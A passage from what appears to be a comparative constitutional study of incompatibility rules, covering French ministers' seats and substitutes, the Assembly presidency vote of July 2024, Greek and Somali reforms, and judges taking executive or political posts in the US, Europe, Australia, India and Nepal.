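Senator Marcel Prelot, who wanted to repeal France's ban on ministers sitting in parliament, reconstructed the reasons for it in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois constitutionnelles* (1967). He was somewhat uncertain about them because France had published only part of the drafting records. One argument drew on Montesquieu and the separation of powers. Others were that running a department leaves no time for anything else, and that a minister should serve the general interest while a deputy speaks for particular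 interests.

Prelot thought the most pressing argument for incompatibility in 1958 was the constant fall of cabinets. Under the previous constitution, a deputy who helped to bring down one cabinet could hope for a ministry in the next, and if that cabinet fell too, he still had his seat. Article 23 made this less attractive because a deputy who accepted a ministry would be out of parliament, perhaps for years. The French drafters were worried that members would bring down governments to get offices, whereas English reformers in the 1690s had worried that the King would use offices to control members.

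### Substitutes who kept the seat warm

The drafters then softened the rule. When a deputy became a minister, a substitute took over the seat and could not stand against that minister afterwards. Ministers could also remain mayors or presidents of departmental councils.

In Prelot's view, these concessions defeated the rule's purpose. The substitute kept rivals out of the seat, so a minister could hope to win it back and had good reason to look after the constituency. Nearly all ministers did, and one called himself his constituency's "moral deputy". Ministers from outside politics also started seeking local office, encouraged by towns that wanted an influential mayor.

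Prelot declined to name anyone and gave no figures, so readers have to take his word for this part of his case. His account of the spring of 1967 is easier to check. All but two ministers stood in the March elections. On 1 April those who had won seats, except the prime minister, resigned from the government. On 3 April they voted for the president of the National Assembly, the lower house, and helped their group get a favourable share of committee places. Most of them became ministers again on 6 and 7 April, and their substitutes took their seats in the Assembly a month later. Until then the government was short of its majority, so it could not risk an important debate.

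The ministers could do this because French law gives a new minister a month before the ban takes effect. The seat is suspended during that month, since the minister may not vote or draw a parliamentary allowance and the substitute takes over only when the month ends.

### Letting ministers come back

In France until 2008, a member of parliament who became a minister had no seat to return to after being dismissed, while a minister recruited from outside parliament could go back to their old job. An explanatory text from the Assemblée nationale objected to this unequal treatment. It also objected that some of the substitutes who had taken over ministers' seats resigned only to cause a by-election, at public expense, that would bring the former minister back. In Britain, by contrast, ministers had once fought by-elections on taking office.

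The constitutional revision of July 2008 made the replacement temporary by adding a few words to article 25. The Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 9 juillet 2008* (2008) records these words. A minister now recovers the seat one month after leaving the government. If the minister declines to return, the substitute cannot stay. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws and rules on disputed parliamentary elections, decided in January 2009 that a by-election must then fill the seat.

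The change is fair to ministers, but it weakens the argument that seemed most urgent in 1958, because a deputy who wants to be a minister now risks little by helping to topple a cabinet and joining the next one.

The 2008 change also gives substitutes a stake in the government's survival. Previously, a substitute could keep the seat until the next general election even if the minister left office. Now a substitute who helps to vote the government out will normally lose the seat about a month later, when the former minister returns to it. Substitutes therefore have much the same motive to support the government as Britain's payroll vote, even though ministers themselves cannot hold seats.

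### The vote of 18 July 2024

President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and the elections that followed produced no majority. Seventeen members of Gabriel Attal's government won seats. The month-long suspension should have kept all seventeen from voting when the new Assembly chose its president on 18 July. The statute was written for deputies who become ministers, but the Constitutional Council had held since 1976 that it also covered ministers who become deputies, with the month starting when the result was declared.

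Under the same statute, however, the ban does not take effect if the government resigns before the month is over. Attal had offered his government's resignation on 8 July, and Macron accepted it on 16 July, two days before the vote. The ministers stayed on to run day-to-day business.

Avril, Camby and Schoettl, in the Revue politique, predicted before the vote that the ministers could take part once the president had formally accepted the resignation. They cited 1967 and June 1988, when Michel Rocard's ministers resigned to help elect Laurent Fabius to the same post. Opponents relied on article 23 itself, which has no exception for ministers who have resigned but are still at work. The exception that does exist is badly worded. It lifts the ban, but the bar on voting during the month is in a separate sentence, and lawyers disagreed about how the two fit together.

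Attal and other ministers voted. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du jeudi 18 juillet 2024* (2024), no candidate won an absolute majority in the first two rounds. In the third, where the candidate with the most votes wins, Yaël Braun-Pivet of Macron's camp received 220 votes, the Communist André Chassaigne 207 and Sébastien Chenu of the far-right National Rally 141.

Braun-Pivet won by 13 votes. If 13 of her votes came from ministers and the law had barred them from voting, she would have tied with Chassaigne at 207, and he would have won because the Assembly's rules give a tie to the older candidate. The ballot was secret, and the official record doesn't show how many of the seventeen ministers voted, so nobody can be certain that they decided the result. But they probably did if most of them voted for their own side's candidate, as one would expect.

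Most of the problem came from the month's delay before substitutes could sit. Without the ministers' votes, seventeen constituencies would have had no say in the choice. If the law had seated the substitutes on the first day, they would presumably have voted much as the ministers did, and Braun-Pivet would have won without any minister voting. The rules therefore did not necessarily cheat Chassaigne of a fair win.

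#### No court would review the vote

Mathilde Panot and other deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise took the matter to the Constitutional Council, which rejected their applications on 31 July because the constitution gives it no power to review the election of the Assembly's president. The Corte costituzionale's *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2024-58/59 ELEC del 31 luglio 2024* (2024), a note by the Italian constitutional court's research service, points out that the Council had given the same answer in 1988. It had also done so in 1986. The Council therefore never decided whether the ministers were entitled to vote.

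Marine Le Pen, who led the National Rally's deputies, challenged the election of the Assembly's president before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. In October the court declined to hear the case, holding that the Assembly exercises national sovereignty when it chooses its president. The Conseil d'État's *La contestation de l'élection du président de l'Assemblée nationale* (2024) adds that the court cannot hear such a case even if no other court can.

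Two associations and a parliamentary group instead challenged a decree on cyberdefence data that Attal had signed as a minister on 19 July, the day after he voted. They argued that by voting he had chosen his seat and lost the power to sign. The Conseil d'État's *La règle d'incompatibilité* (2024) explains why the court disagreed. Someone who holds both posts loses the seat to a replacement, but the ban does not by itself affect their powers as a minister.

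That ruling also weakens a complaint made over the summer. The caretaker government lasted 67 days, far longer than the month allowed for choosing between the posts, and a commentary in the Revue politique argued that Stéphane Séjourné was no longer foreign minister when he travelled to Lebanon and Israel in August. On the court's reasoning, the overrun put his seat in doubt but did not affect his position as minister.

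The remedy makes sense for a rule that protects parliament, and it avoids public doubt about which decrees are valid. But it does not address votes that ministers have already cast. A drafter who copies it should name a court to hear challenges to those votes and set a deadline of a few days.

The ministers were also voting in a chamber that had lost its strongest means of controlling them, since the Assembly cannot vote out a government that has already resigned. Balage El Mariky and Mazars (2025), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, found that the caretakers behaved fairly well, issuing 340 decrees, half as many as in the same period a year earlier, but that parliament had made little effort to supervise them.

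A week after the vote, Cukierman, Brossat and colleagues (2024), in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à préciser le statut de Gouvernement démissionnaire*, proposed to extend article 23 expressly to governments that have resigned. Their bill would also require the president to appoint a new prime minister within eight days of a resignation. The first change would settle the legal argument. But without a quicker way to seat substitutes, seventeen seats would have no vote in the same situation, and a party could win or lose the Assembly's presidency depending on which deputies were ministers.

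### Greece leaves the seat for later

Greek ministers may sit in parliament, and most do. According to *Η απόσυρση της ντροπής* (2026), an opinion piece on HuffPost Greece, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis proposed in April 2026 to separate the two posts after the 2027 elections. The piece supported the proposal, arguing that ministers control the state machinery and keep their constituencies, so ordinary members end up asking them for help to get things done for voters, which keeps political favours alive.

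The text his party, New Democracy, put to parliament was much vaguer. It would have amended article 81 of the constitution to let a law passed by an enhanced majority decide which other posts and roles were incompatible with being a minister or deputy minister. It did not deal with the minister's seat directly. Enikos' *Βουλή* (2026) reports that in the committee debate on 9 July, the New Democracy member Panagis Kappatos stressed that the amendment involved no automatic removal of members, no temporary deputies and no replacement by runners-up.

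The proposal left out the details, but this did not reassure members who could guess what they might be. Giorgos Kotsos, also of New Democracy, was willing to discuss the idea and saw some value in bringing specialists into government from outside parliament. But he rejected the version in which a new minister resigns the seat and the first runner-up takes it, because he thought it would not make parliament more credible or government more effective. Giannis Kefalogiannis defended the proposal as a way to remove organisational detail from the constitution. He also mentioned Britain, where ministers are expected to sit in parliament.

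Giving up a seat would be riskier for a Greek minister than for a French one. Greek voters mark their preferences among the candidates on a party's list, so the runner-up who would take the seat is usually a party colleague who competed for the same votes. That rival could then spend years building a local following. In France, a substitute cannot run against the minister they replaced.

On 23 July Evripidis Stylianidis, who was presenting the party's proposals for constitutional change, withdrew this one. Papadomanolakis (2026), in *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, reported strong reactions within the governing majority and wrote that Mitsotakis had backed down at a meeting of his members. Stylianidis presented the withdrawal as a sign of respect for the members' freedom of conscience. In Greece, one parliament chooses which articles of the constitution to revise and the next settles the text.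 On 24 July Enikos reported that the first vote would follow on Monday, so the party had dropped the ban before voting began.

The ban needed the votes of people who hoped to be both members and ministers. The English total ban of 1701 overcame the same difficulty with a long delay, but Mitsotakis offered a delay of only about a year, too short for an ambitious member to ignore the ban. He might have done better to offer a guaranteed return to the seat from the start, though this would have given substitutes the same motive for loyalty that they have in France.

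### Somalia tells its ministers to choose

Unlike Greece's government, Somalia's went ahead with its reform. The provisional constitution of 2012 set up a parliamentary system, and its article 97 allowed members of parliament to serve as ministers. A new constitutional text removes that permission. WardheerNews' *Somalia's Constitutional Dispute Deepens as Government Moves to Bar MPs from Cabinet* (2026) reports that the office of Burhan Aden Omar, who chairs the commission implementing the changes, told ministers with seats to give up one of the two posts between 14 April and 14 October 2026. A member who accepts a government post from then on loses the seat.

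The commission says the change will separate the legislature from the executive more clearly and strengthen accountability. Critics of President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, whose view WardheerNews shares, oppose the change and ask who authorised the commission to replace an agreed provision. They say the 2012 text came out of a broad political settlement and the new one lacks comparable consent, so the commission is enforcing a disputed constitution as if everyone had accepted it.

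Much of this objection would apply to any amendment made the same way. The critics' other argument, that the ban changes the nature of a parliamentary system, is weaker, since Sweden and other parliamentary countries already have such a ban. Procedure matters especially for this kind of rule, though, because it forces particular people out of their jobs by a certain date. Those people will look for reasons to think the rule doesn't bind them, and they will have a good one if the government has not settled whether its constitution is valid.

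### Testing what a ban does to members' work

The manoeuvres of 1967 and 2024 show how politicians respond to a ban when a single vote matters. Finding out how a ban affects members' work in an ordinary week requires comparing many members over many years.

France also prohibits deputies and senators from holding local executive posts, such as mayor, under a law that applied from 2017 and is the subject of the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2014* (2014). This ban looks promising to study, because a researcher could compare the attendance of members who had to give up a post as mayor with that of members who never held one, before and after the change.

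Members chose which post to keep, which makes it hard to measure the law's effect on attendance. Suppose that of 100 deputies who were also mayors, the 50 who cared least about parliament left to run their towns. The average attendance of the other 50 would be higher than the old average for all 100, even if none of them had changed their habits. A researcher would have to follow the same people over time and check that attendance in the two groups had followed similar trends before the law.

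Even a clear result would mostly show how members divide their time. A mayor is not part of the national executive, does not answer to the Assembly and cannot offer deputies ministerial posts, so better attendance after 2017 would be weak evidence on whether a ban on ministers makes legislators more independent. It would be more relevant to Prelot's complaint that ministers kept tending their constituencies.

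The 2008 revision allows a closer test. Before it, substitutes could expect to keep their seats if the government fell, and afterwards they could expect to lose them. If wanting to keep their seats makes substitutes more loyal, they should have voted against the government less often after 2008, relative to other deputies of the same party. The comparison would have to use recorded votes, because votes in a secret ballot like the one of July 2024 cannot be traced to individual deputies. Only a few dozen substitutes sit at any one time, too few to reveal a modest effect in a single parliament.

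## Keeping judges out of political office

A parliament can cope with a few members who owe their jobs to the government, because hundreds of others can outvote them. A court is much more vulnerable, because one judge or a panel of three or five decides each case, and in most countries the people who lose cannot vote the judges out.

A judge who also has a government job may have to rule on her own acts, as Marta Lind did when the village appealed against her quarry permit. She can step aside, but frequent recusal strains a court. Suppose the land court has three judges who hear every appeal together, and Lind steps aside from all the quarry cases. The two who remain may disagree, with nobody to break the tie. If a substitute sits in her place, the justice minister, who is Lind's cabinet colleague, may well choose the substitute. Calabresi and Larsen note that a recusal can also decide a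 close case on a court with a fixed membership. If a justice who would have been in a 5 to 4 majority at the US Supreme Court steps aside, the vote is 4 to 4 and the lower court's ruling stands.

Recusal does not remove a judge's hope of being appointed to another post. Many constitutions stop governments from dismissing judges or cutting their pay, but a judge with a secure job can still want a better one. Ryan Black and Ryan Owens (2016), in *Courting the President*, compared American appeals judges who were plausible candidates for the Supreme Court with those who were not. When a seat fell vacant, the plausible candidates voted more often for the president's preferred outcome and for the government's side, while the others did not. The study concerns promotion within the courts, which no incompatibility rule prevents, but the prospect of becoming an ambassador or a minister could tempt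 a judge in the same way.

### The gap in the American Constitution

The US Constitution bars members of Congress from executive and judicial office, but it has no rule against a judge holding executive office. The delegates of 1787 had two chances to add one. The New Jersey Plan, which William Paterson introduced on 15 June as the small states' alternative to the Virginia Plan, would have barred judges from holding any other office during their service and for a period afterwards, the length of which was left blank. The delegates debated the plan for nearly three days, but the records contain no mention of this clause. James Wilson of Pennsylvania listed thirteen differences between the two plans, including three about the courts, but did not include the ban on judges holding other offices.

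On 20 August Charles Pinckney proposed that no Supreme Court judge should hold another federal or state office at the same time. The convention sent his proposal to a committee, which never reported it back.

Virginia's ratifying convention did notice the gap. It asked the first Congress for an amendment, drafted by George Mason, that would have barred federal judges from holding any other office or receiving its profits, but Congress declined.

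Calabresi and Larsen suggest that the delegates may simply have overlooked the two proposals, since both were part of large packages. They think it more likely that people did not yet see judging as clearly distinct from executive work, and saw no harm in using judges' talents elsewhere. Wilson gave that reason himself when someone at Pennsylvania's ratifying convention objected to the omission. He said that many states did not "limit the usefulness of their best men". But most of the early state constitutions did bar judges from executive posts.

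### Judges with second jobs

Presidents soon used this gap to give judges diplomatic posts. In 1794 George Washington sent John Jay, the first Chief Justice, to negotiate a treaty with Britain. Senator Aaron Burr protested that such posts exposed judges to the influence of the executive, but after three days of debate the Senate confirmed Jay by 18 votes to 8. Anger over the treaty helped to defeat John Rutledge's nomination as Jay's successor. In 1799 John Adams made another Chief Justice, Oliver Ellsworth, an envoy to France, and Ellsworth held both positions at once, according to the Heritage Foundation. Thomas Jefferson complained that the executive was drawing judges into its "vortex" by letting them expect other offices.

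The most awkward case was John Marshall, who served as both Secretary of State and Chief Justice until 4 March 1801. As secretary he signed and sealed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace, but failed to deliver it. The new administration withheld it and Marbury sued. Marshall wrote the Supreme Court's 1803 decision in *Marbury v. Madison*, even though the case arose from his own oversight. The Court held that Marbury had a right to the commission, but that it could not order delivery because the statute giving it that power was unconstitutional. The decision is the classic authority for the power of American courts to strike down laws.

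A ban on holding both offices would not have kept Marshall off the case, because he had stopped being Secretary of State two years earlier. Keeping him off would have taken recusal or a rule against judges hearing cases about their former departments. Drafters who want to stop judges from reviewing their own actions therefore need to cover past jobs as well as present ones.

Pinckney, by then a senator, proposed a constitutional amendment in 1800 to bar judges from holding other offices, and later a statute, but neither passed. After Jefferson's party came to power, however, presidents largely stopped giving judges important political posts. The main exception in the nineteenth century was the five justices who sat on the commission that settled the disputed presidential election of 1876. Most other judges who took outside work did more routine jobs, such as arbitrating boundary disputes.

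The practice caused trouble again in 1945, when President Harry Truman made Justice Robert Jackson the chief American prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Jackson left the Court for a year, which added to his colleagues' work. Some of them were jealous, and Chief Justice Harlan Stone was furious.

Eighteen years later President Lyndon Johnson asked Chief Justice Earl Warren to lead the inquiry into the murder of John F. Kennedy. Warren refused at first. He thought the appointment went against the spirit of the separation of powers and would take him away from a heavy workload. He also thought the inquiry might lead to lawsuits nobody could foresee, and that he would have to step aside from any that reached the Court. He went through the earlier examples too, from Jay and Ellsworth to Jackson, whose absence he said had caused "divisiveness and internal bitterness on the Court".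 Johnson insisted and Warren gave in.

Calabresi and Larsen use this episode to argue for a formal ban, which would spare judges from having to refuse a president. If the Chief Justice, who had no higher judicial post to hope for, could not say no, a trial judge who wants promotion will find it harder to do so. Calabresi and Larsen counted 46 states whose constitutions substantially separate judicial from executive office. The federal separation rests mostly on convention, which has held fairly well. Calabresi and Wexler write in *Article I, Section 6* that no recent justice has held an executive post.

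### The judges on the Sentencing Commission

In 1984 Congress created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that federal judges would have to follow. The president appoints its seven members. At least three must be federal judges, whom the president selects after considering a list of six from the Judicial Conference, the judges' policy-making body. These judges can stay on the bench while they serve on the commission.

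Defendants soon objected that Congress was using judges for political work. In *Gubiensio-Ortiz v. Kanahele* (1988), a federal appeals court agreed and struck the commission down. The court wanted a "clear cut prophylactic rule" that Congress may not require judges to serve on bodies that make political decisions. John Mistretta, who had pleaded guilty to a cocaine offence, made a similar argument to the Supreme Court and lost eight to one.

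In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Constitution restricts legislators but has no comparable rule for judges. The careers of Jay, Ellsworth and Marshall suggested to the majority that the founders intended this. The majority also drew on a distinction from the 1790s, when Congress asked the federal circuit courts to assess disabled veterans' pensions, subject to review by the Secretary of War. The judges refused to do this as courts, but some thought they could do it as individual commissioners. On this view, a judge on the Sentencing Commission uses administrative power there, not judicial power. The majority wrote that the Constitution lets judges wear two hats and "merely forbids them to wear both hats at the same time".

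The majority rejected an absolute ban, then asked whether this particular job undermined the integrity of the courts. It noted that no judge had to accept the job, and it expected few recusals, since judges already rule on challenges to procedural rules they helped write. It dismissed as "fanciful" the idea that the president could influence judges by appointing some of them to the commission, because he could not remove them from the bench.

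The majority worried more about public confidence in the courts. Recusal can keep a biased judge off a case, but it doesn't remove the impression that the courts as a whole have taken a side. The majority warned that politicians may not use the courts' reputation to "cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action". It upheld the commission because the commission's only task was to guide sentencing, which judges had always done.

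Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, mainly because the commission had no power except to make laws. This objection would have applied even if no judge had sat on the commission. He also gave reasons to doubt that its work was neutral, quoting a commissioner who complained that the guidelines permitted equivalent sentences for aggravated assault and for smuggling $11,000 worth of fish. Ranking crimes this way involves value judgements that voters normally leave to legislators.

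The majority was probably right about the text, but too quick to call the president's influence fanciful. It concedes in a footnote that a trial judge who joins the commission gets the higher salary of an appeals judge. Under the ineligibility rule, better pay is enough of a temptation to bar a member of Congress from an appointment. Limiting the president's choice to a list of six judges helps, but the three he picks will still owe him a post and perhaps a raise. Critics also complained that judges who had served on the commission went on to hear cases challenging its work.

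### Opening a task to every judge

Calabresi and Larsen, who strongly disagreed with the majority's reasoning, proposed a simpler test. A judge should take on an executive task only if it is available to every other federal judge on the same terms. Any federal judge can naturalise citizens or conduct weddings, so judges could keep doing both. Jay's embassy, Jackson's prosecution and the seats on the Sentencing Commission would all fail the test, because presidents chose particular judges for them.

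The test is easy to apply, since nobody has to decide whether a task is political, and it prevents the president from favouring particular judges. But it does not stop judges from reviewing executive decisions that they or their colleagues made. If Lind's parliament lets every judge on the land court grant quarry permits, Lind no longer enjoys a special favour, but the village is worse off, because every judge who might hear its appeal now grants permits too.

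Calabresi and Larsen are confident that no president or Congress would give real executive power to the whole judiciary. That is plausible for diplomatic posts, but less so for tedious work, which a government might be glad to pass on. The pension law of the 1790s gave an executive task to whole courts at once. The justices objected that a cabinet officer could overrule them, and assigning the task to all the judges equally did not solve that problem.

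The word "available" also needs a careful definition. If any judge may apply for a post but the minister chooses among the applicants, the post is formally open to all judges, yet the minister keeps all the influence. A drafter using the test could require that every judge hold the power, or that judges take turns or draw lots. Calabresi and Larsen would also make explicit exceptions for law reform commissions and the councils that run the courts, but somebody still has to choose their members. The test works best alongside a rule that no judge may hear challenges to the kinds of decisions she makes herself.

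### The same case in Strasbourg

For European states, the limit comes from a court's test rather than a constitutional clause. The European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to "an independent and impartial tribunal", and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a state has denied this right. The Court asks whether someone in the applicant's position had objectively justified reasons to doubt the tribunal's independence or impartiality. It does not require states to follow any theory of the separation of powers.

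Procola, an association of dairy farmers in Luxembourg, challenged the state's levies on milk above a quota before the Conseil d'État, which both advised the government on draft rules and judged complaints about them. Four of the five members who rejected the farmers' case had already advised on the rules in dispute. The European Court of Human Rights (1995) held that doing both jobs in the same case was enough to cast doubt on the body's impartiality. Frati and Kayser recount in *The milk story that shook the justice system* that the ruling forced Luxembourg to review its judicial system thoroughly, and that the country moved these cases to separate administrative courts.

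The next dispute, *McGonnell v. the United Kingdom* (2000), came to the European Court of Human Rights from Guernsey, a self-governing island under the British Crown. Guernsey's senior judge, the Bailiff, also presided over its parliament and headed its administration. Richard McGonnell lived in a packing shed on his vinery and wanted planning permission for it. In June 1990 Graham Dorey, the Deputy Bailiff, presided while the parliament adopted a plan that ruled out houses on McGonnell's land. Five years later Dorey, by then Bailiff, presided over the court that heard McGonnell's appeal against a refusal based on that plan. Seven lay members sat with him and unanimously dismissed the appeal without giving reasons.

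Guernsey's own Court of Appeal had held that the Bailiff could properly do both jobs, because he was not responsible for what the parliament decided. A Bailiff had explained that he would use his casting vote against any proposal unless his conscience forbade it. The Strasbourg judges still found a breach, without requiring proof that Dorey was biased. Le Sueur (2011), in *McGonnell and the Bailiffs of Jersey and Guernsey 11 years on*, quotes the central passage, which relies on the "mere fact" that Dorey had presided when the parliament adopted the plan.

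In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights set a limit to this rule in *Kleyn and Others v. the Netherlands*. People who lived or worked along the Betuweroute, a planned Dutch freight railway, had appealed to the Dutch Council of State, which, like Luxembourg's, both advised and judged. The Council had advised on a bill that set the procedure for planning such projects, and its advice mentioned the railway by name. The Court found no breach by twelve votes to five. The majority reasoned that the Council had advised on how the government should choose a route and then judged the route that ministers chose, so the advice and the appeals did not involve "the same case" or "the same decision".

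The dissenters had the better argument about institutions. Judge Thomassen pointed out that the Court had developed the concept of "the same case" for individual judges who dealt with one set of proceedings twice. She thought the Court should interpret it broadly when a whole body both advises the government and judges it. She added that the appellants did not learn in advance which members would hear their case, or whether those members had worked on the advice. Judge Tsatsa-Nikolovska wanted to forbid the same people from doing both jobs, however remote the connection between the two, and suggested a bench of members who only judged. Even the majority doubted that the Council's safeguard would always be enough, since the Council reconsidered who sat on the bench only if a party complained.

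The Dutch Council of State now carries out its two tasks through separate divisions. Its members may not hold elected public office or practise as lawyers or tax advisers. According to an English text of the Council's governing act, the government may exempt a member from some of these bans for a fixed period, during which the member keeps the title but performs no duties on the Council.

The Finnish case came closest to testing whether holding both offices is itself a breach. A restaurant company in Helsinki had lost a dispute with its landlord over cellar space. Three professional judges heard the appeal with two lay experts, one representing landlords' views and the other tenants'. One of the experts was also a member of parliament. In *Pabla Ky v. Finland* (2004), six of the seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights found no breach. Parliament had passed the relevant law on commercial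 leases on 17 February 1995, thirty days before the expert won his seat, and the majority left open what it would have decided if he had taken part in passing it. The dissenter, Judge Borrego Borrego, quoted Montesquieu and thought that no member of a national parliament should be a judge at the same time.

In practice the Strasbourg test works like a strict form of recusal. Under it, Lind could not hear the quarry appeal, but she could still sit on the family court and stay in the cabinet. The remedy also comes late, as McGonnell lost his appeal in June 1995 and did not win in Strasbourg until February 2000. A state that wants to avoid such cases has to separate the jobs in advance, as Luxembourg did.

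### The Lord Chancellor and the law lords

*McGonnell* raised questions about the Lord Chancellor, a cabinet minister who also presided over the House of Lords, headed the judiciary and could sit as a judge in the country's highest court. Two weeks after the ruling, Lord Patten asked whether the government would now make him step down as head of the judiciary. Hansard (2000) records that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, answered no, saying that the decision was confined to the Bailiff's special position and his role in one case. According to history.gg, a website on Guernsey's past, the Lord Chancellor did say that he would no longer hear cases whose outcome would benefit or harm the government.

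Irvine read the ruling correctly, since the Strasbourg judges had decided only McGonnell's case. But his answer left him to decide which cases affected the government he served in. Three years later, in June 2003, Tony Blair's government announced that it would abolish the office of Lord Chancellor, and Irvine's successor, Lord Falconer, said that he would not sit as a judge.

Parliament kept the title of Lord Chancellor but removed most of the conflicts between the holder's roles. Under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the Lord Chief Justice became head of the judiciary, and the Lords now elect their own speaker. The Lord Chancellor remains a minister and usually runs the justice department. The law lords, senior judges who had been full members of the upper house, became justices of a new Supreme Court in October 2009. Serving judges may not sit or vote in the Lords.

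The ban changed the law lords' conduct little, because their senior member, Lord Bingham, had already said in June 2000 that they would avoid matters of strong party controversy and bear in mind that speaking on a bill might disqualify them from a later case. Its main benefit was that people no longer had to trust the law lords to restrain themselves. Parliament lost some of the legal knowledge that defenders of the old system valued, but the ban ends with retirement, and several former justices with peerages, including Lord Hope, have returned to the Lords.

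Reforming the Lord Chancellor's office had a larger drawback, because a Lord Chancellor who was also the senior judge had both the standing and the motive to defend the courts in cabinet. In November 2016 newspapers attacked three judges who had ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to begin leaving the European Union. Lord Thomas, the Lord Chief Justice, later complained that the Lord Chancellor, Liz Truss, had failed to defend them properly. Critics of the old arrangement were still right that no minister should be a judge, but a country that separates the jobs should decide who will speak for the judges.

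### Germany's ban and the way back

Section 4 of the German Judiciary Act, an ordinary statute, forbids judges to perform judicial tasks and legislative or executive tasks at the same time. It lists exceptions, including court administration, university teaching and examining. Like Virginia's clause of 1776, the section covers exercising power, not just holding a title. Because the exceptions are listed, German judges do not have to guess which harmless tasks they may accept, whereas American judges have to work this out from convention and a code of conduct.

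A German judge who wins a seat in parliament stops judging but can usually return to the judiciary afterwards. Jens Maier, a judge in Dresden, sat in the federal parliament for the far-right AfD from 2017 to 2021 and then asked for his job back. Saxony had to take him, and assigned him to a small local court. The state's justice ministry then asked a disciplinary court to retire him, arguing that his return would damage public confidence in the courts. The court agreed, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision in October 2023. In Berlin, another disciplinary court refused a similar request about a different former AfD member of parliament. Less than two months later, police arrested her on suspicion of joining a plot to overthrow the state.

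The right of return makes politics less risky for judges, much as the French change of 2008 did for ministers. But a returning judge is expected to be impartial, unlike a minister who returns to parliament. If the only objection to a judge is his political record, retiring him also lets the government influence who may judge. A waiting period for every returning politician would treat them all alike, but would keep out many who could judge fairly.

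### An Australian judge as a minister's reporter

Australia's leading case arose from a plan to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. Some Ngarrindjeri women said the bridge would desecrate a site sacred to women, and others disputed this. Under a federal heritage law, the minister for Aboriginal affairs could block the work, but only after considering a report from a person he had nominated, and he chose Jane Mathews, a Federal Court judge.

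In *Wilson v Minister for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Affairs* (1996), Australia's High Court held by six to one that Jane Mathews could not prepare a heritage report for the minister while she was a judge. The majority accepted, as the US Supreme Court had in *Mistretta*, that judges may take on some outside tasks as individuals if they consent. But if a task was closely connected to the government, the judge had to be able to do it independently of the minister's wishes and without making political choices. Mathews's task failed this test because she was in effect a ministerial adviser, weighing heritage against other interests to help a politician make a political decision. A year earlier, in *Grollo v Palmer*, the High Court had let Federal Court judges authorise telephone taps, which they did independently.

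Justice Michael Kirby dissented, citing the many Australian judges who had led public inquiries. He had a point about the value of a judge's independence, particularly when a minister has to settle a bitter dispute. The majority replied that a government borrows this independence when it puts a judge's name on its advice, and quoted *Mistretta*'s warning to that effect. The two courts therefore agreed on the danger and disagreed mainly about how close to judging a task must be for a judge to take it on. The *Wilson* test is more useful to an Australian drafter than asking whether the job harms the judiciary's integrity, because the drafter can apply it before an appointment.

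The outcome was hard on the women who wanted the site protected. Mathews had already finished her report, and the ruling deprived it of legal effect. In 1997 Parliament passed an act that exempted the bridge from the heritage law. The women had not chosen Mathews, but they lost their inquiry because the minister appointed her. A rule on judges' outside work should cover work already done, and might let another reporter take over the evidence.

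### Judges who leave for politics

An ordinary incompatibility rule lets a judge campaign for office and resign only if she wins. A resign-to-run rule makes her resign when she becomes a candidate. The code of conduct for US federal judges has such a rule, and so does Louisiana. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld Louisiana's rule against Ernest Morial, a state judge who wanted to run for mayor of New Orleans. The court accepted that a campaigning judge might be tempted to misuse his office, and that a judge who lost might return to the bench holding grudges against some people and owing favors to others.

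Resigning does not undo a ruling that a judge made with a political job in mind. In 2017 the judge Sergio Moro convicted Lula, by then Brazil's former president, of corruption. The conviction kept Lula out of the 2018 election, which Jair Bolsonaro won. Moro then left the bench to become Bolsonaro's justice minister. Because he never held both posts at once, he would have complied with any incompatibility rule. In 2021 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that he had not been impartial in Lula's case.

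A cooling-off period addresses this by barring former judges from political posts for a set time, which makes it an ineligibility rule. Michigan's constitution bars judges from non-judicial elective office until a year after they leave the bench. Texas barred its judges from the state legislature for the full term they had won, even if they resigned. The US Supreme Court narrowly upheld that rule in *Clements v. Fashing* (1982). One plaintiff was a justice of the peace who would have had to wait up to two years.

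The right length for a bar on government jobs after retirement depends on who might reward the judge. In *Jobs for Justice(s)* (2021), Madhav Aney, Shubhankar Dam and Giovanni Ko studied Indian Supreme Court cases involving the government between 1999 and 2014. In politically important cases, judges were more likely to write judgments in the government's favour if they were due to retire long enough before an election for that government to give them a job. Those who ruled for the government were also more likely to get a prestigious post. A bar that lasts until after the next general election therefore guards against this better than a fixed one-year bar, because the government that gained from the ruling may have lost power by then.

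India has no such bar on political careers. Abhijit Gangopadhyay resigned from the Calcutta High Court in March 2024, joined the governing party two days later and won a seat in parliament that June. In June 2025 the Chief Justice of India, B. R. Gavai, said that judges who resign to contest elections or take government jobs soon after retiring raise serious ethical concerns. He and several colleagues had promised not to accept such jobs, but their promise doesn't bind other judges, who probably need a rule more.

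At the other extreme, Article 132 of Nepal's 2015 constitution bars former Supreme Court judges from government office for life, with a few exceptions. In September 2025 mass protests brought down the government, and many protesters wanted Sushila Karki, a former Chief Justice with a reputation for opposing corruption, to lead the country. President Ram Chandra Paudel made her interim prime minister on 12 September, and she called an election for 5 March 2026. Lawyers challenged the appointment in the Supreme Court under Article 132, while her defenders argued that it was necessary. Karki had left the bench in 2017, so even a five-year cooling-off period would have allowed her to take the post lawfully.

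## Defining the offices covered and enforcing the rule

The lawyers who challenged Sushila Karki's appointment in Nepal could rely on a clause that explicitly named former Supreme Court judges. Such clauses are often much vaguer. The American one covers "any Office under the United States", and lawyers have argued for two centuries about which posts it includes. They also disagree about who may enforce it, and a breach that nobody can challenge in court may go on for years.

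### Whether a president could stay in the Senate

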